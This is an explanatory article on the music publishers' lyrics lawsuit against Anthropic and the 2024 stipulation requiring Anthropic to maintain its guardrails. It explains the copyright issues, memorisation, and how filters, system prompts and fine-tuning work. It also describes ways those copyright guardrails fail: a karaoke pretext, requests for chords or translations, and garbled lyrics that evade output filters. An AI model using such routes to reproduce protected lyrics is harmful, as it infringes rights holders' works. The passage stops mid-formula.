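# Anthropic's partial settlement with music publishers over song lyrics

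## Why did music publishers sue Anthropic?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a series of language models (programs that answer written requests with text). On 18 October 2023, eight music publishers sued the company in a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee. They alleged that Anthropic had copied their lyrics to build Claude, without permission or payment, and that Claude reproduced those lyrics for users who asked. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Suit Says Anthropic AI Model Copies Song Lyrics* (2023) described the case as apparently the music industry's first against a maker of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request.

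Fourteen months later, the two sides settled one part of the dispute. In a stipulation, an agreement between the parties to a lawsuit that a judge can make enforceable, Anthropic agreed to keep up its measures against lyrics in Claude's answers. The lawyers signed it on 30 December 2024, and Judge Eumi Lee made it an order on 2 January 2025. The lawsuit continued, and the same publishers filed a second one in January 2026. Fortune (2026) put the 2023 suit at roughly 500 songs and the second at more than 20,000 works.

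### What a music publisher owns

A recorded song carries two separate copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* defines a musical composition as the music and any accompanying words, and its author is generally the composer and the lyricist. A sound recording is a fixed series of sounds, and its author is the performer or the record producer. Songwriters commonly assign their rights in the composition to a publisher, who finds paying users and shares the income with them. Record companies usually hold the rights to recordings. When Claude writes out a lyric, it uses the words of the composition but none of the recorded sound, so the complaint comes from the publisher.

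Publishers earn money from lyrics separately from the tune. They license them to intermediaries such as LyricFind and Musixmatch, to websites that display them, and for karaoke videos. A fan who looks up a chorus on a licensed site pays nothing, but the publisher still earns something from the licence. In the lawsuit, the publishers said that an unlicensed source of lyrics lowers the value of the licences they sell. Anthropic (2024) argued in its opposition to their request for an early court order that, because lyrics already have a price, a court can work out later what the company owes, if anything.

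### How lyrics enter a language model and come out again

To train a language model, developers gather billions of texts and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. For Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, the text came from public web pages, datasets that the company licensed and crowd workers. Anthropic said that it had not sought out lyrics and that any in the training data had come with the rest of the web text, partly through datasets that non-profit groups compile for researchers.

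The parties agreed that the finished model contains no file of songs that a user could open. The publishers' own expert, the computer scientist Ben Zhao, wrote that a generative model is not a simple database of its training material and that it holds mostly conditional probabilities. But those probabilities can make a passage so likely that the model reproduces it closely or word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Repetition is a large part of the cause. The words of a hit song appear in the same order on many web pages, whereas a typical blog post appears once, and every copy pushes the model's parameters in the same direction during training. Developers remove duplicates partly for this reason. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's output occasionally reproduces existing text, particularly text that this process missed.

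Suppose, for illustration, that a lyric is 300 tokens long and that the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the correct token has a 90% chance at every step, the chance of getting the whole lyric right is 0.9^300, or about two in a hundred trillion. At 99% per token it rises to about 5%, and at 99.9% to about 74%. A model therefore has to have memorized a lyric almost perfectly to reproduce it reliably. If it has memorized the lyric slightly less well, the same request can produce the correct words once and a garbled version the next time. Software that always chooses the most likely token is more dependable, because the correct token only has to rank first at each step. Zhao conceded that anyone trying to extract lyrics from Claude was unlikely to get consistent results. Safeguards that blocked some requests and missed others would have made the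 results even less consistent.

### The complaint of October 2023

The plaintiffs were Concord Music Group, Capitol CMG, Universal Music Corp., Songs of Universal, Universal Music – MGB NA, Polygram Publishing, Universal Music – Z Tunes and ABKCO Music. They belong to three corporate groups, Universal, Concord and ABKCO. They say they own or control rights in millions of compositions, and they listed 500 in an exhibit to the complaint. *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics* (Brittain, 2023) gives as examples the Beach Boys' "God Only Knows", the Rolling Stones' "Gimme Shelter" and Beyoncé's "Halo".

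To gather evidence, the publishers had the firm BCGuardian ask Claude for the lyrics of each listed song and record the answers. The complaint set some of these answers beside the real lyrics. For example, the publishers alleged that a user who asked Claude for Katy Perry's "Roar" received a nearly identical copy of its lyrics. They alleged the same about Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive", but Anthropic later found, among the exhibits of the publishers' own expert, a request for that song that Claude had refused on copyright grounds. Both results can be genuine, since Anthropic described its safeguards as generally effective but admitted that they were not perfect.

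The publishers made four claims under the federal Copyright Act, which the Tennessee court later summarised in its opinion in *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. One was direct infringement, which means copying, distributing or displaying a protected work oneself without permission. The publishers alleged that Anthropic did this both when it copied lyrics to train Claude and when lyrics appeared in Claude's answers. A court could accept one of these allegations and reject the other, and the distinction shaped much of the later case.

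Two more claims concerned secondary liability, which is responsibility for infringement by others, in this case Claude's users. Contributory infringement applies to a company that helps or induces others to infringe, and vicarious infringement applies to one that has control over the infringers and profits from what they do. These claims matter most if a judge decides that the user who typed the request, not Anthropic, made the copy. The last claim was that Anthropic had removed or altered copyright management information, such as a song's title, author and owner, which the law forbids in certain circumstances.

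For money, the publishers turned to statutory damages. An American copyright owner who has registered a work in time can ask for a sum within a range that Congress fixed, instead of proving an actual loss. The range is $750 to $30,000 for each work, and the ceiling rises to $150,000 if the infringer acted wilfully. The publishers sought the highest figure. For the listed songs the arithmetic is short:

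500 songs × $150,000 = $75 million

At the bottom of the range, the same 500 songs would bring $375,000. The publishers could reach $75 million only by proving wilful infringement of every song and persuading the court or jury to award the maximum for each. Damages are awarded per work, not per copy, so a song counts once whether Claude reproduced it once or ten thousand times, and the number of songs listed matters more than the number of people who saw the lyrics. Violations of the rule on management information carry a separate award of $2,500 to $25,000 each. One violation per song, at the maximum, would add $12.5 million.

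### The request for an immediate order

The publishers did not want to wait for damages at the end of the lawsuit, so on 16 November 2023 they asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while the case is undecided. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023) asked the court to order Anthropic to put effective guardrails on its existing models, so that Claude would stop producing the publishers' lyrics, and to stop using unauthorised copies of the lyrics to train future models. Guardrails are the measures Anthropic says it uses to try to prevent Claude from producing infringing copies of protected text. The request covered everything in the publishers' catalogues, well beyond the 500 listed songs.

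Judges grant such orders sparingly because they bind a defendant before the plaintiff has proved its case. A plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case ends, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that a later payment cannot remedy, and a court may refuse the order solely because the plaintiff has not shown it. The publishers said that they were losing control of their works, credit and goodwill, and bargaining power with the companies that license lyrics. Anthropic answered that the publishers' economic expert had cited no data. It also argued that the matter was not urgent, noting that the publishers or their agents had been drawing lyrics out of Claude as early as June 2023 and had said nothing for about four months.

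### Anthropic's first answer

Anthropic's first response largely avoided the question of copyright. *AI firm Anthropic seeks dismissal of music publisher lawsuit on jurisdiction grounds* (Complete Music Update, 2023) reported that the company filed a motion arguing that Tennessee had no connection with the conduct in dispute. The motion also attacked the publishers' motives, calling the suit a "negotiating tactic disguised as a federal court complaint", as quoted in *AI Music Copyright Defendant Says Tennessee Jurisdiction Strikes Wrong Beat* (Mealey's, 2023).

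Anthropic then filed its defence on copyright on 16 January 2024. It said it did not want Claude to produce lyrics, and that any that got through were a "bug" and not a "feature". It argued that a judge had nothing left to order about Claude's answers, because it had strengthened its guardrails since the suit began. It said that before the publishers filed their motion, it had also offered to work with them on wider guardrails for their whole catalogues. By Anthropic's account, the publishers replied that the catalogue changed constantly and referred it to a public list of song titles that did not include the lyrics.

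Anthropic also stressed that the publishers had no evidence of anyone but themselves and their agents getting these lyrics out of Claude. It said ordinary people look lyrics up on the web. The lack of evidence was a weaker point than it sounds, because discovery (the exchange of evidence between the parties) had barely started and the publishers could not see what other users had typed into Claude.

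On training, Anthropic relied on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts apply it case by case by weighing four statutory factors:

- **The purpose and character of the use.** A use that adds a new purpose or character is "transformative", and this counts in the copier's favour. Commercial use can count against it. Anthropic said that it had used lyrics to teach a model how language works, which is not what songs are for. The publishers said that the purpose was to supply their lyrics on demand.
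- **The nature of the work.** Creative writing has stronger protection than a collection of facts, which helps the owners of songs. Anthropic replied that this factor seldom decides a case.
- **The amount taken.** Anthropic had copied whole lyrics, as the publishers pointed out. Anthropic argued that a copier may take a complete work if its purpose requires that much, and that training requires text on an enormous scale.
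- **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.** The publishers saw a growing market in licences for AI training, which free copying would stifle. Anthropic denied that any such market existed for lyrics, and said that nobody gives up a karaoke licence because a model has trained on the song.

Anthropic could cite earlier cases in which courts had allowed copying to build a new technology, including Google's searchable database of books and a tool that detects plagiarism in student essays. None of those products wrote new text on request, so the comparison is debatable.

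In weighing the market factor of fair use, courts have looked at lost licence fees in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. No copier could win on this factor if every unpaid fee counted as harm, since fair users haven't paid for the use in question, but ignoring all unpaid fees would leave new kinds of licence unprotected, however many companies were buying them. In January 2024 the publishers could point to AI companies' deals for news, images and audio, but according to Anthropic they had shown no licence of their own with a language model developer.

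Anthropic also argued that no developer could license enough text to train a general-purpose model, at any price. Even if that is right, it applies to the training data as a whole, and Anthropic conceded in the same brief that a deal with these particular publishers was possible.

Above all, Anthropic asked the judge not to decide fair use yet. It said other courts would reach the question on a full record, at summary judgment or trial. A judge grants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. It usually comes after discovery and can end a claim permanently, whereas a preliminary injunction rests on a prediction of who will win. Complete Music Update (2024) noted how much the argument had changed since November and reported that the publishers were meanwhile urging the Tennessee court to keep the case.

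### From Tennessee to California

On 24 June 2024 the court held that it lacked personal jurisdiction over Anthropic, meaning the power to bind the company. Concord has its headquarters in Tennessee, but a plaintiff's location does not by itself give a court jurisdiction over the defendant. The publishers had to show that Anthropic had aimed its conduct at the state, and the court examined the links they offered.

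Three of Anthropic's 261 employees lived in Tennessee. One was a senior manager, but all three worked from home for teams in California, which the company had merely allowed. Three Tennessee businesses had allegedly licensed Claude, but nothing suggested that Anthropic had sought them out because of their location. Anthropic's website was open to people everywhere, including Tennessee. The publishers pointed out that Claude could recommend sights in Nashville and explain how to make the city's hot chicken. The court was not persuaded, because a user anywhere could ask the same questions, and it found no evidence that Anthropic had made sales to Tennessee customers through the site.

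The judge could have dismissed the suit but transferred it to the federal court for the Northern District of California, partly because the request for an injunction was urgent and still pending. That request had gone seven months without a ruling, and the court held the publishers partly responsible for the delay, since they had "made a strategic decision to sue a California-based company" in Tennessee and had taken the risk that came with it. The opinion did not rule on any copyright question.

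The publishers filed a renewed motion in California on 1 August 2024. According to the case history in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Judge Lee took over the case later that month and heard argument on 25 November. Five weeks later, with the motion still undecided, the two sides signed their agreement on guardrails.

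## What did Anthropic and the publishers agree?

Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails, to put similar ones on new models and products, and to respond in writing when the publishers complained that the guardrails had failed. In exchange, the publishers dropped one of their two requests to the judge. Anthropic paid nothing under the agreement and received no licence to use the lyrics.

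Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) is seven pages long, and lawyers' names and case history take up most of it. The word "Proposed" is still in the title because the lawyers drafted the order and Judge Lee signed their draft. Both sides had to accept every phrase, which probably explains why some passages commit the parties to less than they seem to on a first reading.

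### The motion behind the agreement

The publishers' motion of November 2023 made two requests, one about guardrails and one about training. *What Anthropic's Deal with Music Publishers Does and Doesn't Do* (Barcott, 2025) quotes the motion's demand that Anthropic "implement effective guardrails". When the publishers renewed the motion in California in August 2024, they kept the training request but asked only that Anthropic "maintain its already-implemented guardrails".

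Changing the verb to "maintain" made the request easier to grant, because the judge no longer had to decide what counted as "effective" guardrails. The order would only require Anthropic not to weaken them. Anthropic had already told the Tennessee court that its new measures made it unlikely that any user could get substantial parts of the listed songs out of Claude. The publishers doubted this. In their renewed motion, they wrote that the guardrails "appear far from perfect", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's client alert on *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

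Complete Music Update (2024) reported Anthropic's argument that, by making the softer request that the court keep the guardrails in place, the publishers had "effectively conceded" that they worked. The request did imply that the guardrails were useful, but not that they worked fully. The publishers had no assurance that the measures would last, because Anthropic had adopted them voluntarily and could withdraw them. Law360's *Parties To Music Publishers' AI Suit Brief Injunction, Motion To Dismiss* (2024) reported that in September the publishers described the order they wanted as narrow, while Anthropic answered that there was no evidence its newest models would produce the lyrics.

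The motion was a year old when Judge Lee heard argument on 25 November 2024. The docket of *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC* shows that the publishers had filed a motion in Tennessee to find out its status. The California hearing lasted four hours, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) described the judge pressing the lawyers on both fair use and the proposed order. *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, reported that she also "strongly recommended" that the parties settle the guardrails question between themselves. Her advice makes sense, since the publishers wanted her to order Anthropic to do something it said it was already doing.

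A separate hearing on Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of the suit followed on 19 December. *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (Levy, 2024) reported that Judge Lee appeared likely to throw out allegations about infringement by third parties (Claude's users). The lawyers signed the agreement eleven days later. The hearing may have made a modest but certain order more attractive to the publishers, though they did not publicly give that reason.

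### The duty to keep the guardrails

The parties defined guardrails as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs of copyrighted content". The word "seeks" let Anthropic avoid guaranteeing that the measures succeed, while "asserts" let the publishers avoid vouching even for Anthropic's account of what the measures are for. Barcott, who works for an advocacy group on AI transparency, inferred that Anthropic had apparently convinced the publishers that its guardrails were sufficient. The definition doesn't support that inference, and the publishers' own brief is evidence against it.

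Anthropic's main promise is to maintain the existing guardrails in its current models and products, and to apply guardrails to the text input and output of new language models and products in a way consistent with the existing ones. It may change how the guardrails work, as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

Input here means what a user types, and output means what Claude writes back, so Anthropic can stop a lyric by blocking either the request or the answer. For future products, Anthropic's promise covers only text. If Anthropic released a system that sang, the publishers would have to argue that the underlying lyrics counted as text output, and the agreement does not settle whether they would.

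The agreement probably had to allow changes to the measures. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a filter designed for one model may work badly on the next. Users also find new ways around filters. If the agreement had fixed the measures as they stood in December 2024, they would have protected the publishers less and less over time.

The weak point is the word "materially", because the agreement gives no starting figure against which to measure a decline. Suppose a tester had sent Claude 1,000 requests for lyrics in December 2024 and received lyrics 10 times, and that after an update the same requests produced lyrics 15 times. Anthropic could correctly say that its guardrails' success rate had slipped from 99% to 98.5%, while the publishers could correctly say that failures had risen by half. Chance might also explain the whole difference, since two runs on an unchanged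 system could easily differ by five.

A judge settling such an argument would want to know how the guardrails originally performed. But Anthropic did not agree to run regular tests, publish results or keep old versions available for comparison. Outsiders cannot provide this evidence either, because the details of the guardrails remained redacted, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. Barcott objected that this secrecy stifles critical scrutiny and makes it harder for other companies to adopt similar measures as a standard.

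The rule against weakening applies to changes in the guardrails, but a new model can leak more lyrics without any such change. If the next version of Claude has memorised twice as many songs and Anthropic gives it the same filter, more lyrics will probably get through. Anthropic could argue that it had applied its guardrails consistently, as it promised. The publishers could reply that a filter that lets through more lyrics is not consistent with the old one in any sense that matters to them. It is not clear which side a judge would favour.

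### One complaint, step by step

The agreement also set up a complaints procedure. Suppose that in March 2025 an ABKCO employee asks Claude for the lyrics of "The Ferryman's Umbrella", a song invented for this example and not on the list of 500. Claude refuses, but when she says she is preparing a karaoke sheet for a birthday party, it writes out the second verse.

ABKCO starts by notifying Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are not effectively preventing such output. The agreement doesn't specify a format for the notice or a minimum number of failures. ABKCO can complain about a single verse, because the clause covers lyrics that Claude reproduces "in whole or in part". The clause also covers derivative works, meaning new works based on an older one, so ABKCO could also complain about a French translation of the verse.

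Anthropic must then respond "expeditiously" and investigate. The agreement doesn't specify a number of days, so if Anthropic stayed silent for three weeks, ABKCO could complain but couldn't point to a missed deadline. ABKCO must cooperate with the investigation in good faith, which would presumably mean handing over the exact request, the date and the version of Claude. In the signed text, "good faith" describes the publishers' cooperation, although Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute* applied it to Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic's engineers repeat the karaoke request 200 times and get the verse six times, a rate of 3%.

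Anthropic must then reply in writing. It can explain in detail when and how it will deal with the problem, for example by extending a filter to karaoke requests by 15 April. Or it can state clearly that it does not intend to act, perhaps because it thinks the fix would block too many harmless requests. The agreement does not oblige it to give reasons for a refusal. A notice therefore obliges Anthropic only to look into the matter and answer, so Levy's summary that it requires the company's "direct intervention" is too strong.

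If ABKCO dislikes the reply, it can ask Judge Lee to deal with the matter quickly. It may not have to wait for a reply, since the parties kept the right to go to court throughout the procedure. The agreement expressly allows Anthropic to refuse to act, so ABKCO would have a stronger argument if it could show that the December 2024 guardrails would have stopped the karaoke request and that a later change weakened them. To show that, it would need the missing baseline. If the old guardrails would also have let the verse through, Anthropic has kept its promise to maintain them.

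A lyric in one of Claude's answers does not by itself put Anthropic in breach of the agreement. In March 2026 the publishers told the court that the guardrails had failed to block some lyrics, including those of "White Christmas", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*. Those examples could help the publishers prove infringement, because the agreement did not resolve their claims. To prove a violation of the order, they would need evidence that Anthropic had removed or weakened the guardrails, failed to extend them to a new product, or ignored a notice.

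Anthropic accepted the California court's jurisdiction over any dispute about the agreement, which the court may enforce "by all lawful and appropriate means". The agreement sets no penalty, such as a fixed sum for each lyric that gets through. A court can ordinarily hold a party in contempt and fine it for disobeying an order, but judges are reluctant to do so when the duty is vague, and a defendant could dispute what "expeditiously" and "materially" mean.

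### Which songs, whose songs and for how long

The notice procedure covers the lyrics of any composition that the publishers own or control, not just the 500 songs listed in the complaint. The publishers say they have rights in millions of compositions. The parties attached no list of titles and set no cut-off date, so songs that a publisher buys later appear to be included. This avoids the problem of a constantly changing catalogue, which had hampered the earlier talks about wider guardrails. But the publishers have to find the failures themselves, one request at a time if necessary.

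The agreement is less clear about songs with shared ownership. A hit song often has several writers, each with a different publisher. In the agreement's background section, the parties recorded that the publishers allege rights in their songs "in whole or in part". The notice clause refers only to songs the publishers own or control, and does not specify whether a 20% share would be enough.

As written, Anthropic's duty to maintain its guardrails is broader than the notice procedure. The definition of guardrails covers copyrighted content in general and mentions the publishers' works only as an example, so a novelist or a rival music company might also benefit if Anthropic maintains them. However, only the eight publishers can send notices under the agreement. Sony and Warner were not among them and brought their own suit in 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic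 over alleged theft*.

The right to send notices lasts only while the first case is pending. It should have survived the roughly 90-day pause that Judge Lee ordered in April 2026, because a pause does not end a case. The right would end with a final judgment or a full settlement. The publishers' second case is a separate proceeding, so if the first case ended earlier, the notice procedure would apparently end too, even if the same companies were still in court over Claude and lyrics.

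The promise to maintain the guardrails has no end date. The publishers could argue that it is therefore permanent, or at least that it outlives the lawsuit. Anthropic could answer that the agreement took the place of a preliminary injunction, which lasts only until the court decides the case, and that nobody would expect the substitute to last longer. Anthropic's argument looks somewhat stronger, though a court would have to decide.

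### Why "partial settlement" can mislead

The agreement resolved one part of one motion and left all four of the publishers' claims in place. News reports, including Gizmodo's *Anthropic Agrees to Stop Claude Chatbot's Ability to Spit Out Lyrics*, often called it a settlement, but a settlement normally ends a claim, usually for money. Barcott also used the word but warned readers not to be fooled by it, and compared the deal to a temporary truce.

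The publishers had asked Judge Lee to make Anthropic keep its guardrails. She denied the request as moot, meaning that she had nothing left to decide, because Anthropic had now promised to keep them and she could enforce that promise.

Law360's *Music Publishers, Anthropic Agree To Lyric Output Injunction* (2025) reported that the judge had granted a "stipulated preliminary injunction", and Pillsbury called it a "partial injunction". Whether the order is called an injunction makes little practical difference, since Anthropic is under a court order either way. The distinction matters more for precedent, because Judge Lee made none of the findings that a contested injunction requires. Another owner of lyrics therefore cannot cite the order as a ruling that Claude's answers infringed copyright.

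The publishers later gave up their claims of contributory and vicarious infringement in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), filed on 20 April. "With prejudice" means that they cannot bring those claims again. Anthropic had so far declined to sign a stipulation dismissing them on those terms. Four days later, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Judge Lee told the parties to try to agree on the dismissal by 15 May. The publishers then filed a new complaint without the two claims, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026). Neither the April notice nor the order changes the guardrails agreement.

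The agreement does not restrict training. The parties wrote that they still disputed the publishers' request on that subject and that nothing in the agreement affected it. Morgante (2025), in *Amazon-Backed AI Company Agrees to 'Guardrails' On Using Copyrighted Lyrics*, mistakenly described guardrails around Anthropic's use of lyrics to train Claude. Anthropic could have trained a new model on every song in the publishers' catalogues without breaking the agreement, as long as the model had consistent guardrails. Whether copyright law allowed such training was a separate matter. Judge Lee refused the publishers' training request in March 2025.

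The parties agreed that neither the text of the deal nor anything they said in connection with it is an admission of liability, fault or wrongdoing. They also agreed that the deal replaces all earlier negotiations and understandings on the same subject, written or oral, so the publishers cannot now enforce, for instance, Anthropic's 2023 offer to work on guardrails for their whole catalogues.

### How the two sides described the deal

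The publishers presented the order as a vindication. Universal, speaking for the group, told Music Business Worldwide that it was pleased with the court's approval of the guardrails, "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims against Claude's infringing outputs". It called the agreement a positive step and stressed that the lawsuit was continuing, including the request about training. Gizmodo's *Music Publishers Say They're Very Confident in Case Against Anthropic* shows that by March 2025 the publishers had gone further, saying that Anthropic had "already conceded the merits" of their claims about Claude's answers by signing the agreement.

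That claim is hard to reconcile with the clause in which the publishers agreed that no one was admitting anything. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to sign. It promised to continue something it already did, and it avoided the risk of a worse order.

Anthropic presented the agreement as a continuation of existing policy. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*, a spokesperson said that "Claude isn't designed to be used for copyright infringement" and that the company already had numerous processes to prevent it. Anthropic added that it looked forward to showing that its use of copyrighted material for training was consistent with the law. The statement doesn't mention the one thing that had changed, which is that Anthropic could previously have switched its guardrails off without asking anyone but would now have to answer to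 a judge.

Lawyers and commentators disagreed about which side had gained more. Quinn Emanuel called the order an interim victory for the publishers. Luiza Jarovsky, a writer on AI governance whom Barcott quoted, saw a strategic win for Anthropic because she thought its lawyers had shifted the judge's attention from training to Claude's answers. Barcott disagreed slightly, since the publishers had expressly preserved their objection to training.

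The hearing supports Barcott, because Judge Lee spent much of it asking about fair use. But Jarovsky had a point about tactics, because once the guardrails were under court order, it was harder for the publishers to argue that they needed a ban on training to keep their lyrics out of Claude's answers. They acknowledged something close to this in March 2025, when they said that the judge had treated the agreement as an important part of her decision on the rest of the motion.

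Barcott also thought the agreement made a wider deal between Anthropic and the music industry more likely, because neither side would want to risk a trial. The same publishers filed their second suit a year later.

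## Do the guardrails stop Claude from reproducing lyrics?

The guardrails do not always stop Claude from reproducing lyrics. According to the publishers, Claude continued to produce some of their lyrics after Anthropic strengthened its guardrails, and Anthropic has never said that the measures are perfect. It is much harder to establish how often they fail, because neither side appears to have published a failure rate and the largest body of evidence in the case comes from conversations before April 2024.

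### How developers keep lyrics out of answers

A developer can start by removing duplicates from the training data, so that the model memorises less. But software that looks for identical web pages will miss copies of a lyric on different sites, because each site surrounds the words with different advertisements, chord symbols and comments. Comparing passages instead of whole pages catches more of these copies. Even then, one copy of the song usually stays in the data, including every repetition of its chorus.

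After the main training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of how it should respond, which can include requests for lyrics paired with refusals. Fine-tuning changes how the model tends to respond but leaves most of the memorised text in place. It works best on requests that resemble the examples. A guitarist who asks for the chords to a song may receive the words as well, because the request doesn't look like one for lyrics.

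A quicker method is to add a rule to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer can change these in an afternoon without retraining the model. Models usually follow such instructions, but not always. The rule also applies only to services whose system prompt includes it, and a business that builds its own service on a model normally writes a separate prompt.

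Filters are separate software that checks text going into or out of the model. An input filter can stop an obvious request before the model responds, but it runs too early to check how the model would answer a less obvious one. An output filter compares the answer with a reference collection of protected lyrics, so it can catch a lyric whatever the user asked for. But it will miss songs that are not in the collection, and translations, which share almost no words with the original.

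The developer also has to decide how strict the output filter should be. If it blocks any answer that shares 15 consecutive words with a listed song, a poorly memorised lyric with a mistake in every line might pass. A five-word limit would catch that lyric but would also block ordinary sentences and reviews that quote a single line.

Developers combine these measures because each can catch what another misses. If a model wrongly answers 5% of requests for lyrics and a filter misses 10% of the lyrics that reach it, one request in 200 yields lyrics (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). That assumes the two failures are independent, which they probably aren't, because an odd request that gets past the model's training may also produce garbled lyrics that are harder for the filter to match.

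### What Anthropic uses, and since when

Anthropic told the Tennessee court in January 2024 that it removes duplicates from its training data. The clearest public description of its filters is in the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup's ruling in a separate lawsuit that book authors brought against the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Alsup wrote that additional software filtered what users sent to Claude's underlying model and what the model sent back. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, so he did not need to examine how well the filters worked.

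A ruling on evidence in the publishers' case hints at how one of the filters may work. In *Order re Discovery Disputes*, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to hand over material from what its lawyers called an "external dataset or hash corpus". A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text, and two passages with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The collection held the lyrics of the original 500 songs and other works whose titles and artists Anthropic could list. An output filter would need a collection like this, but a developer could also use one to clean training data, and the public version of the order does not include its purpose. Van Keulen allowed the parties to redact the collection's name because of potential harm to Anthropic.

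The public evidence about the system prompt is second-hand. 0dev's *Anthropic Updates Claude System Prompts to Strictly Block Copyrighted Lyrics and Text* briefly summarizes an analysis by the software developer Simon Willison. It reports that the prompt instructs Claude to decline requests for song lyrics, poems and book passages, even if users claim the text as their own work. Anthropic publishes these instructions, so they are the easiest of its measures for an outsider to inspect.

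It is less clear how Anthropic has used fine-tuning. Claude has refused some requests on copyright grounds, but a refusal could come from fine-tuning, the system prompt or a filter. The publishers point to a fine-tuning dataset that Anthropic released on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. They say it contains requests for lyrics to songs in the lawsuit, and that Anthropic's reviewers chose answers with accurate lyrics over those with inaccurate ones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). If so, at least some of the data would have taught a model to supply accurate lyrics, though later training could have taught it to withhold them.

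The two sides also disagree about when the guardrails began. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that it "has always had guardrails in place". The publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. The two sides may mean different things by "guardrails", since a model that sometimes refuses to copy text has a kind of guardrail even without a filter for songs. Anthropic later said that it had long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). A dated list of the measures would settle most of this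 disagreement, but neither side appears to have published one.

### What Claude produced

The publishers set out their evidence in March 2026, when they asked Judge Lee to rule on the main questions without a trial. They sorted Claude's answers into actual lyrics, distorted versions of them, and new lyrics that could substitute for human-written ones.

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers wrote that their investigation had produced "verbatim or near-verbatim copies" of the lyrics to all 499 songs in the first case, in response to direct requests. Robert Leonard, their linguistics expert, compared Claude's answers with the lyrics and also found substantially verbatim overlap. But the publishers had the listed songs tested before they sued, so at least some of this evidence predates the strengthened guardrails.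 The count also doesn't include how many requests each song took.

The distorted versions include what the publishers call "mashups and mangled copies", in which Claude changed a lyric or mixed it with other text. They say lyrics also appeared when users asked for something else, such as a translation, chords, homework help, an article designed to rank well in search engines, or a new song on a given topic. In many cases, they say, the user hadn't asked for existing lyrics. These answers are harder for guardrails to catch than answers to direct requests for lyrics, because the request looks innocent and the answer may match the original only in places.

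The guardrails are not designed to stop Claude from writing new lyrics. The publishers give the example of an advertiser who has Claude write a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. If the jingle copies no particular song, an output filter has nothing to match, so the publishers would still have this complaint even if the guardrails worked perfectly.

The line between a mashup and a new song is not obvious, and Judge Lee pressed the lawyers on it. At a daylong hearing on 21 October 2026, she asked how to "slice and dice" the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a second hearing, on 30 October, she said she still couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output. The unclear categories also affect the statistics, because a failure rate depends on which answers count as failures.

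The publishers' examples of lyrics Claude produced after they sued include "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". These three songs are enough to show that the guardrails sometimes fail, but not how often. The publishers sued more than a year before the agreement, so the examples don't by themselves show that the guardrails failed while under court order.

Anthropic answered in April 2026 that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the outputs in question. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the publishers' view that models shouldn't be "verbatim outputting copyrighted content", as he put it in an April 2024 interview. The two sides disagree about how often Claude does this in ordinary use. Music Business Worldwide gave only an impression in January 2025, when it wrote in the headline of an article about Claude and the Beatles that the guardrails "seem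 to be working".

### Five million conversations

Anthropic's records are the obvious place to look for evidence of how people ordinarily use Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Disagree on Prompt Discovery Scope* (March 2025) reported that the publishers wanted every request for lyrics and every answer that contained them. The court instead ordered a statistically significant sample, and the two sides argued about its size.

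They agreed on a planning assumption that about 0.00006 of all exchanges with Claude concerned song lyrics, or roughly one in 17,000. To measure something so rare, an analyst needs a very large sample. With *p* as the expected share and *e* as the margin of error relative to that share, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × e²)

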